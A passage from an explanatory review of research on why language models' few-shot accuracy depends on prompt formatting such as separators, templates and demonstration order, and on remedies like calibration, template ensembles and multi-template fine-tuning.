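| 4 | No | Same in every demonstration | `operation: Atlas`, a private label | Fixed, if finite |
| 5 | Yes | Varies | "sentiment", then "tone" | Each instruction adds evidence |
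| 6 | No | Varies | `triage_acme`, then `route_7G` | Each instruction can add a cost |
| 7 | Mixed | Mostly the same, with errors | "sentimnet", then "sentimemt" | Each error can add a cost |

For formats 1, 3 and 5, Theorem 3.2 limits the error of the actual model, whose probability for an answer is $M(y \mid z)$:

$$\bigl|\,M(y \mid z) - p(y \mid x_{\text{query}}, t^*)\,\bigr| \le \beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon_M$$

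The extra term $\varepsilon_M$ is the difference between the model and the ideal Bayesian predictor. More demonstrations shrink the first term but don't necessarily reduce $\varepsilon_M$.

For formats 6 and 7, Tong and colleagues now claim, more carefully than in March, that the error vanishes if the evidence from the demonstrations grows faster than the total penalty from the unsupported instructions. A few typos among many clean demonstrations do little harm, but a new private label in every demonstration may prevent the model from identifying the task.

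### Instructions outside the training data

In Formats 2 and 4, the instruction can have zero probability under the correct task. Bayes' rule then excludes that task, no matter how many demonstrations follow. Wies and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every token is always possible. Tong and colleagues instead replace the zero probability with one inferred from familiar instructions.

They choose a supported instruction $i_0$ as an anchor and represent it and the unsupported instruction $\tilde{i}$ as lists of vectors, $E(i_0)$ and $E(\tilde{i})$. They then draw a straight line between the two:

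$$E_s = (1 - s)\,E(i_0) + s\,E(\tilde{i}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

At the anchor, pretraining determines the log-ratio $\log\frac{p(i \mid t)}{p(i \mid t^*)}$. The continuation assumption is that this log-ratio extends smoothly along the line and remains finite at the other end. Under this assumption, Theorem 3.3 gives the same exponential decay for the extended predictor. For the actual model, the theorem adds an error $\varepsilon_{M,N}(\tilde{i})$ that depends on the instruction and can change with $N$.

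Most of the result comes from the assumption, which replaces an infinite penalty with a fixed, finite one that steadily growing evidence must eventually outweigh. Tong and colleagues show that transformers built from the usual smooth functions provide one such extension, but they acknowledge that the training data doesn't determine its value. They describe a polynomial that is 0 at every supported instruction and 1 at the new one. Adding a multiple of this polynomial to a model's score for one output would leave its responses to supported instructions unchanged but could change its response to the new one by any amount.

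They summarise the cost of an unfamiliar instruction as

$$\text{error} \lesssim \beta \exp\bigl(-\alpha N + L\,\|E(\tilde{i}) - E(i_0)\|\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the steepest rate at which the log-ratio changes along the line. If the instruction adds 10 nats to the exponent and each demonstration removes 1.4, about seven extra demonstrations make up for it.

That calculation ignores the model error, which Tong and colleagues measured in a small artificial setting. They trained five transformers on modular addition, subtraction and multiplication, where results wrap around like the hours on a clock. Because they had designed the tasks, they could calculate the extended predictor exactly. For each transformer, they found the largest difference between its probabilities and the predictor's at any of 51 points along the line. The table shows the average of these differences over the five models.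 The unit of distance is the typical separation between two supported instructions.

| Distance from the anchor | Gap, 1 demonstration | Gap, 64 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.192 |
| 1 | 0.323 | 0.459 |
| 2 | 0.413 | 0.543 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.562 |

Close to the anchor, the transformers follow the theory fairly well, and Tong and colleagues emphasise this agreement. But an unfamiliar instruction that someone types could easily be as far from a familiar one as familiar ones are from each other. At a distance of 1, a probability can be wrong by 46 percentage points even after 64 demonstrations, so the exponential decay guarantees little accuracy there. That error varied a lot across the five models, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

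### Addition with the wrong symbol

Both papers also include an experiment on Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open language model. Tong and colleagues gave it between 1 and 50 demonstrations of three-digit addition, then a fixed problem whose answer is 1345. The demonstrations always gave the correct sum, but the symbol between the numbers was a plus sign throughout, a multiplication sign throughout, or randomly chosen from multiplication, division and minus signs.

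They tracked how the log-probability of each correct digit changed as they added demonstrations. With plus signs, it hardly changed. With multiplication signs, it changed a lot at first and then settled down, as the theory predicts for a consistent wrong instruction. With random symbols, it still jumped sharply near the end.

The measurement tests the theory only indirectly. The theorems limit how much the answer changes when the template changes, but the experiment measures how much it changes when the number of demonstrations changes. The March paper describes the same curves as gradients with respect to the instruction tokens in its main text, but as changes from one prompt length to the next in its appendix. A curve can also flatten while the model is still wrong. The March appendix plots the log-probabilities themselves, and Tong and colleagues report there that confidence in the correct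 digits recovered with the consistent multiplication sign but stayed low and unstable with the mixed symbols.

Another experiment tests the rate $\alpha$ by having Qwen3-235B-A22B name the sport associated with a country. Some prompts used distinctive national sports as demonstrations, while others used sports that fitted several possible rules. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Demonstrations | Ambiguous | Distinctive |
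|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| 8 | 20.2% | 60.2% |

More demonstrations helped only when they distinguished between the possible rules. This supports the idea that $N$ matters because of the evidence the demonstrations provide, although every prompt used the same template.

### One cost, or one per demonstration?

These results seem to contradict Xie and colleagues' condition, which includes an error for every delimiter. In Tong and colleagues' theory, a repeated template adds a single fixed penalty, which enough demonstrations always outweigh.

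The earlier film review example illustrates the disagreement. Each demonstration multiplies the odds of the verdict concept by 4, and each separator divides them by 5. The table gives the concept's probability, which starts at 10%.

| Demonstrations | Separator counted every time | Separator counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 58.7% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 95.8% |
| 10 | 1.2% | over 99.9% |

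The results differ because the theories assume different processes for producing the repeated text, and each calculation is correct for the process it assumes. If the states of a hidden Markov model don't record which separator a document uses, the model generates each separator anew, and each one counts as new evidence about the concept. Tong and colleagues assume that someone chooses the instruction once and copies it into every demonstration. Given the task and the first copy, the other copies are certain, so they add no evidence.

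Tong and colleagues point out that their distinction comes from this assumption, not from the transformer's design. They also report a controlled experiment in which a transformer learned how many independent pieces of evidence a prompt's instructions represent. It learned this from how strongly instructions at different positions were correlated in its training data.

For real text, the answer probably lies between the two extremes. The chain rule of probability splits the evidence from $N$ separators $s_1, \dots, s_N$ into one term for each:

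$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\frac{p(s_n \mid \text{earlier text}, t)}{p(s_n \mid \text{earlier text}, t^*)}$$

The bound of Xie and colleagues allows every term to be as large as the first, while Tong and colleagues set all but the first to zero. In an ordinary list, the first arrow may be hard to predict, but after several lines with arrows another one is almost certain whatever the task is, so later terms should be smaller. If the separator changes from line to line, there is no reason to expect this, which is consistent with the exception for varying instructions.

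It is less clear whether "instruction" covers a bare separator. The March paper says it represents each prompt template as an instruction, and formally any short string of tokens qualifies, including an arrow. But the examples of instructions in both papers are sentences, field names and mathematical operators. Some of the example prompts also contain arrows and semicolons, but these don't appear in the formulas, where each demonstration is already a pair $(x_n, y_n)$.

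If we treat an arrow as a repeated instruction, the theorems describe only one of its effects. They allow it to suggest the wrong task, but they assume that the model can still tell inputs from labels. A space between demonstrations can make the input-label pairs hard to recover. That would reduce the evidence each demonstration provides, and so lower $\alpha$, rather than add a fixed penalty at the start. Abernethy and colleagues deal with this second effect, but their formula does not account for which task a separator suggests.

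### The arrow as an empty column

A third approach gives the separator a place in the prompt but no identity. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, add an arrow to the regression theories in order to explain task vectors, the vectors that researchers extract from the last label separator. They represent the prompt as

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 & 0 & 0 & \cdots & x_n & 0 & 0 & x_{\text{query}} & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & y_1 & \cdots & 0 & 0 & y_n & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

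The second column of each group of three represents the arrow. It contains only zeros, and the network can recognise it only by a separate code for its position. No column separates the demonstrations, because each one takes exactly three columns.

Dong and colleagues analyse networks with linear attention and look for weights at which training could stop because small changes no longer reduce the error. They find a solution in which the first layer combines each input with its label, as in the earlier regression theories, and fills each arrow column with a weighted sum of all the demonstrations. The networks they trained had weights with a similar structure.

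The vector in an arrow column then works like one blended demonstration. In the earlier regression example, $(1, 0)$ has the label 3 and $(0, 1)$ has the label 2. An equal mixture of the two is the input $(0.5, 0.5)$ with the label 2.5, which still follows the hidden rule because $3 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. Moving the vector into a prompt without demonstrations therefore gives the network a single example of the task.

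A single example can't convey every task. In this theory, a blended demonstration with input $\bar{x}$ and label $\bar{y}$ produces a multiple of $\bar{y}$ for every query, so it can't represent a task that has to work in both directions, such as changing lowercase letters to capitals and capitals to lowercase.

Dong and colleagues confirmed this on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. Task vectors scored 91% on changing letters to capitals and 99% on the reverse, but 55% when the two were mixed, while ordinary demonstrations scored 100% on all three. Ordinary demonstrations had trouble with some other two-way tasks, such as translating between English and French in both directions, where they scored 54% and task vectors scored 35%.

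In this theory, the arrows don't improve the network's predictions, and networks trained with arrows did about as well as networks trained on inputs and labels alone. Arrows become useful when training randomly deletes tokens, because they hold spare copies of information from demonstrations that may be missing. That would be consistent with what Gao and Gao found in Qwen3-4B, where the earlier arrows received a lot of information but disabling a head that attended to them hardly changed the answer.

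Dong and colleagues suggest that position encodings and normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside the network, disturb real models in a similar way, but they don't test this separately. Their theory gives a reason why task information would collect at a separator. The reason applies to any separator character, because replacing the arrow with a colon would leave the matrix unchanged.

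## Do more examples, larger models or special training remove the sensitivity?

None of the three removes the sensitivity to formatting. More examples and larger models usually make answers steadier, but adding examples with worked reasoning can make them less steady. Training on many templates raises accuracy more reliably than it closes the gap between templates.

### Hundreds of demonstrations

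Models newer than GPT-3 have room for thousands of demonstrations. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether order still matters at that length, using open models with about 7 billion parameters on five classification datasets. At each prompt length, the researchers shuffled the demonstrations three times and counted the predictions that changed. On every dataset, a shuffle changed less than half as many predictions with 1,000 demonstrations as with ten.

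Part of this decline probably comes from higher accuracy. For one Llama-2 model, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. When a model gets more questions right by a wide margin, reordering the demonstrations changes fewer of its answers, even if the model is just as sensitive to order as before.

Random shuffles also miss the worst orders. On Clinic-150, a set of user requests with 151 possible labels, Bertsch and colleagues grouped the demonstrations by label. With 1,169 demonstrations, about eight per label, this lowered a Llama-2 model's score by 25.7 points. With only a few demonstrations, grouping made little difference because few of them shared a label. So although order typically matters less as the prompt grows, a bad order can do more harm. This is a reason to shuffle demonstrations copied from a dataset sorted by label.

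Adding more worked solutions to a prompt can make accuracy more sensitive to their order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* measures the standard deviation of accuracy over five random orders of the same demonstrations. It stayed low on classification tasks, but on reasoning tasks such as maths problems it rose with the number of worked solutions. A standard deviation from five orders is rough (its own error is about a third of its value), but the trend appeared in both ordinary and reasoning models. The paper's explanation is that models follow worked solutions somewhat like a course, in which the order of topics matters. Ordering the solutions so that the topic changed gradually raised accuracy by up to 5.4 points on one maths task with 64 demonstrations.

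### The first demonstration

The interaction study by Qin and colleagues is closer to the question of separators, because its templates differ only in details such as capitals and separators. To score a model's sensitivity, they compare the strength of each important interaction under two templates, $I$ and $I'$, and average

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}$$

The score is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. Qin and colleagues tested prompts with zero to three demonstrations. For most models, the score fell most when the first demonstration was added, and more slowly with further ones. They conclude that a single example is enough to establish what the task is.

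That may be true of multiple-choice questions, where demonstrations mainly show that the answer is a letter. But in the Banking77 test by Su and colleagues, changing the separator still moved accuracy by tens of points with up to ten demonstrations. The model had to learn the meaning of every label from the prompt, and more demonstrations help little with that if it can't detect where each one ends.

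Tong and colleagues predict that the influence of a consistent template fades in proportion to $e^{-\alpha N}$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. In the shuffling results, the share of changed predictions falls much more slowly than an exponential that would be useful in practice. If the share had halved between 10 and 1,000 demonstrations, $\alpha$ would be $\ln 2 / 990 \approx 0.0007$. Even if it had fallen to a tenth of its initial value over that range, each further halving would take about 300 more demonstrations.

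This doesn't refute the theorem, because the studies measure different things. The theorem is about changing the template. In its idealised predictor, the order of independent demonstrations has no effect, so any order effect is part of the model's own error, which the theorem doesn't require to shrink. Qin and colleagues do change the template, but they stop at three demonstrations and measure the model's internal interactions, not the probability of an answer. The Banking77 result is also compatible with the theorem, which applies only once $N$ is large enough, and a bad separator could lower $\alpha$. But the result does mean that ten demonstrations are not always enough.

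### Size, tuning and architecture

Qin and colleagues also compared 50 open models, whose scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. Within a model family, larger models were less sensitive, and nearly all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base models.

Mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive than dense ones. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The difference in sensitivity remained when both kinds used a similar number of weights per token. Qin and colleagues suspect that a small change in the template can send the same input through different subnetworks.

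Even the model with the best score is far from stable. Its average change is roughly as large as that of an interaction that keeps its sign but becomes about 4.5 times as strong, which scores 1.27. All the factors that helped (size, instruction tuning, dense design and demonstrations) mainly stabilised interactions among a few words, which were already the most stable.

Accuracy measurements are less consistent about model size. Li and colleagues found that order mattered only marginally more in smaller models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh, cites work by Cao and colleagues on Llama-2-chat. The standard deviation across equivalent prompts rose slightly, from 13.3 points in the 7-billion-parameter version to 15.6 in the 70-billion version. The larger model scored 9.4% with its worst prompt, 45 points below its best.

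The clearest evidence that larger models are less sensitive to formatting comes from Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*. They varied separators, capitalization and the numbering of answer options, much as Sclar and colleagues had, and put two demonstrations in each prompt. The table gives averages over ten tasks, in percentages and percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation over formats | Spread |
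|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 5.8 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The two large models were much steadier, although the spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. GPT-4.1 was steadier than DeepSeek V3 despite being less accurate, a small exception to the pattern Xie, Liang and colleagues found in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. Across 132,000 variants of prompt wording, higher average performance went with lower variance. Some of that pattern is unavoidable, because an accuracy close to 100% has little room to vary.

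The large models may be steadier partly because they write the answer in the required form whatever the template looks like. In a separate comparison on 52 tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues scored the small models first by whether the written answer matched exactly, then by comparing the probabilities of the allowed answers. Switching from exact matching to probabilities reduced the standard deviation over formats from 7 points to 2 for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 5.5 to 3 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 16 to 1.5 for Gemma 2 9B. The small models' figures in the table are close to those for exact matching, so these models might look nearly as steady as the large ones if scored by probabilities.

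### Do newer models still need examples?

The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that later models may no longer need carefully crafted examples but can still be sensitive to phrasing and the requested output format. Tests on 2026 models are scattered, and none of those below changes only the separator.

On one yes-or-no task from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-5.4 did much worse with the standard few-shot prompt than with a simpler prompt that had no examples. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that with the few-shot prompt, the model answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions. Only about half of the correct answers were "yes", so its accuracy can't have been much above 51%. With the simpler prompt, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time and got 143 of 154 questions right (93%). The excess of "yes" answers looks like the label bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.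 But the two prompts also differed in other ways, so we can't tell whether the examples caused the bias.

Two models with similar accuracy can also react differently to a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) measures how much accuracy models lose when they must give their reasoning in a prescribed structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3% and 88.7% on hard maths problems without a prescribed structure, but their scores diverged sharply with one.

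Examples can still help reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 kept improving as the number of worked maths solutions increased, while the non-reasoning model Llama 3.3 70B sometimes got worse. Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% on geometry problems with 16 solutions and 73.1% with 128, and its reasoning became 24% shorter. With its reasoning switched off, it scored only 65.8% with the same 128 solutions, so the gain seems to depend on the model's own reasoning.

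For simple classification, the benefit of adding demonstrations levels off sooner. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150. Accuracy rose and then levelled off early, while the number of invalid labels kept falling, so some of the gain came from learning which labels exist.

### Correcting the output

A user who can't switch to a better model can try to correct the predictions of the one they have. Seleznyov and colleagues compared several methods for this with ordinary two-shot prompts, on eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and 52 tasks. For each model, they tested whether each method reduced the spread across ten formats by a statistically significant amount.

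Batch calibration, which subtracts each label's average score over a batch of queries, did best. It reduced the spread for six of the eight models and raised accuracy for all of them. It requires almost no extra computation.

A template ensemble runs the same question in $N$ formats $f_i$ and averages the probabilities:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, f_i)$$

Averaging predictions across five formats reduced the spread for four models but lowered accuracy. Seleznyov and colleagues examined the individual predictions and found that one bad format could pull down the average. A confident wrong answer in one format can outweigh several less confident correct ones.

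Sensitivity-aware decoding penalises answers whose probability is unstable. Seleznyov and colleagues made copies of each prompt with 15% of the tokens replaced at random, measured the variance $s$ of each answer's probability across the copies, and chose the answer with the highest value of $0.7\,P(y \mid x) - 0.3\,s$. This method had the worst average rank of those tested, probably partly because random replacements damage the question as well as the format, so the penalty also reflects sensitivity to content. The penalty is also small. The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so the penalty can change the chosen answer only when the top two options are within about 11 percentage points of each other.

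Seleznyov and colleagues tested how much unbalanced labels harm batch calibration. They reduced each dataset so that 90% of the examples had the same label, then ranked the methods from 1 (best) by Matthews correlation, a score that a model can't raise by always choosing the most common label.

| Method | Average rank, original data | Average rank, 90% one label |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on mixed formats | 1.7 | 1.7 |
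| Batch calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Two-shot prompt only | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Template ensemble | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

When the labels were unbalanced, calibrated predictions were worse than uncalibrated ones. A company that screens messages for a rare kind of fraud would have unbalanced labels.

All three corrections require the model's probabilities, which commercial interfaces often don't provide. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, Seleznyov and colleagues instead took a majority vote among the answers from different formats, so a format with overconfident predictions still counted for only one vote. The spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy. The standard deviations fell by factors of 2 and 1.7. Averaging five independent scores would reduce them by a factor of 2.2, so voting works about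 as well as plain averaging should. Voting requires a separate run of the model for every format.

### Training on many formats

The simplest way to try to make a model treat all formats alike, so that its output needs no correction, is to fine-tune it on the same examples in many formats. Seleznyov and colleagues did this with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy rose well above that of the two-shot prompts, as expected, since the training data came from the same 52 tasks. But the spread in accuracy across formats fell significantly for only one of the eight models, stayed about the same for six and rose for one.

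The results barely changed when the test formats were new combinations of familiar parts. When the training data came from a general collection of instructions instead of the test tasks, accuracy fell below that of the two-shot prompts.

They also tried rewarding consistency directly. For two versions of a prompt with the same correct answer $y$, the training loss was

$$\text{CE}(\hat{y}_1, y) + \text{CE}(\hat{y}_2, y) + \beta\, \text{JS}(\bar{y}_1 \,\|\, \bar{y}_2)$$

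The first two terms (cross-entropy) penalise wrong answers, and the last (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) penalises any difference between the two output distributions. Training with this loss gave a larger spread and lower accuracy than fine-tuning on mixed formats without the divergence term. Su and colleagues also had no success using random separators in training, so the attempts to train away sensitivity to punctuation have so far achieved little.

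Training on differently worded templates works somewhat better. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. Each dataset had several human-written templates that differed in wording and structure. The score was Rouge-L, which measures an answer's overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

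Training on many templates instead of one raised the score with the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3 0.6B. The gains were smaller for the larger models, and several of the methods lowered the worst score for Llama 3.1 8B. After training, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40% to 57% of performance.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also compared training with adding four demonstrations to the prompt. For Llama 3.2 1B, demonstrations raised the average score from 0.051 to 0.192, far below the 0.479 from fine-tuning on one template. For Qwen3 8B, a much stronger model, demonstrations gave 0.660 and the best multi-template training gave 0.673. With the worst template, demonstrations gave 0.469 and training gave at most 0.485. A few demonstrations can therefore bring a capable model close to what training achieves, though they make every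 prompt longer.

Two training methods more elaborate than plain multi-template training rarely beat it, and the experiments show why. PPCL adds a consistency term like the one above. It made the Llama models' outputs more alike on new examples from the training tasks, but the advantage disappeared on other tasks. CoIN trains the model to compute similar internal vectors for the same question in different templates. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that the vectors were more similar at the end of the correct answer, but the effect nearly vanished at the end of the prompt, where the model has to start answering.

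### Merging the gradients

In his thesis, Sadrieh looks for the cause of the sensitivity in the training step. When the same example is written in different templates, each version produces its own gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to every weight. Ordinary training averages these gradients. For 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates produced changes in opposite directions, and averaging reduced the overall size of the update by about a fifth.

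This conflict is much rarer than chance would predict, since five gradients with random signs would conflict in 94% of the weights. Some cancellation is also desirable, because the parts of an update that depend on the template should disappear.

The thesis introduces two ways of merging the gradients. Prompt-TIES works in three steps:

1. It sets the smallest 20% of the entries in each gradient to zero.
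2. For each weight, it adds up what remains and takes the sign of the total.
3. It averages only the entries that have this sign.

Suppose four templates produce changes of +0.5, +0.4, −0.1 and −0.2 in one weight, and the first step keeps all four. The ordinary average is +0.15. Prompt-TIES drops the two negative entries and averages the other two, which gives +0.45. The other method, Prompt-DARE, instead starts by deleting a random 20% of the entries and scaling up the rest.

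To judge the results, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* separates two kinds of variation. Let the global span be the difference between the best and worst template's average score, and the local span the average difference between the best and worst score on a single question. The share of the variation that no fixed ranking of templates can explain is then

$$1 - \frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}$$

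This share averaged 54%, so comparing template averages misses more than half of the variation. The share is also high for a model that guesses, because its guesses on individual questions differ between templates, but these differences average out over many questions. The share was highest on hard tasks such as ANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, so guessing may account for some of it.

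On the two small models, the merging methods roughly halved the variance on individual questions, among those the model got right with at least one template. Merging lowered accuracy somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B but not on Qwen3 0.6B, and it did little to narrow the gap between the best and worst templates. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, the merging methods lost their advantage over other methods. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA's additional weights don't line up in a way that lets them be merged one by one.

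A model that answers consistently can still be wrong. Sadrieh picked the six questions from COPA, a test of cause and effect, on which ordinary multi-template training gave the least consistent answers. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. The choice of questions also favours Prompt-TIES, since almost any other model would look more consistent on the questions where the ordinarily trained model was least consistent.

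### Reporting a range

As long as the sensitivity remains, a score from a single format is incomplete, and evaluators can report a range instead. Mehta reports the spread over formats with a bootstrap interval, which comes from recalculating the spread on many random resamples of the results. DOVE, a benchmark described in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, varies delimiters, the numbering of answer options, the wording of the instruction and the demonstrations together. Varying them together matters because these choices can interact, as order and template did in Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B.

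A range need not cost more than a single score. Suppose that an evaluator can afford 4,000 answers, that the model is right 70% of the time on average, and that its accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points over formats. If all the answers come from one randomly chosen format, the estimate of average accuracy has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{0.04^2 + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{4000}} = 0.041$$

or 4.1 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of format. If the evaluator instead takes 20 random formats and asks 200 different questions in each, the error is

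$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04^2}{20} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{4000}} = 0.012$$

or 1.2 points. The same answers also reveal how much the format matters. The 20 scores will have a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, of which chance accounts for $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 200}$, or 3.2 points. Variances add, so subtracting the squares gives $\sqrt{5.2^2 - 3.2^2} = 4.1$, close to the true value of 4. With only 20 formats, this estimate could easily be off by a point or more.

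The standard deviation is also easier to compare between studies than the spread, because it doesn't automatically grow with the number of formats. Finding the best and worst formats takes a more directed search, such as the one by Sclar and colleagues. Neither the standard deviation nor the spread measures how many individual answers depend on the format. To measure that, the evaluator has to ask at least some of the same questions in several formats and count how often the answer changes.
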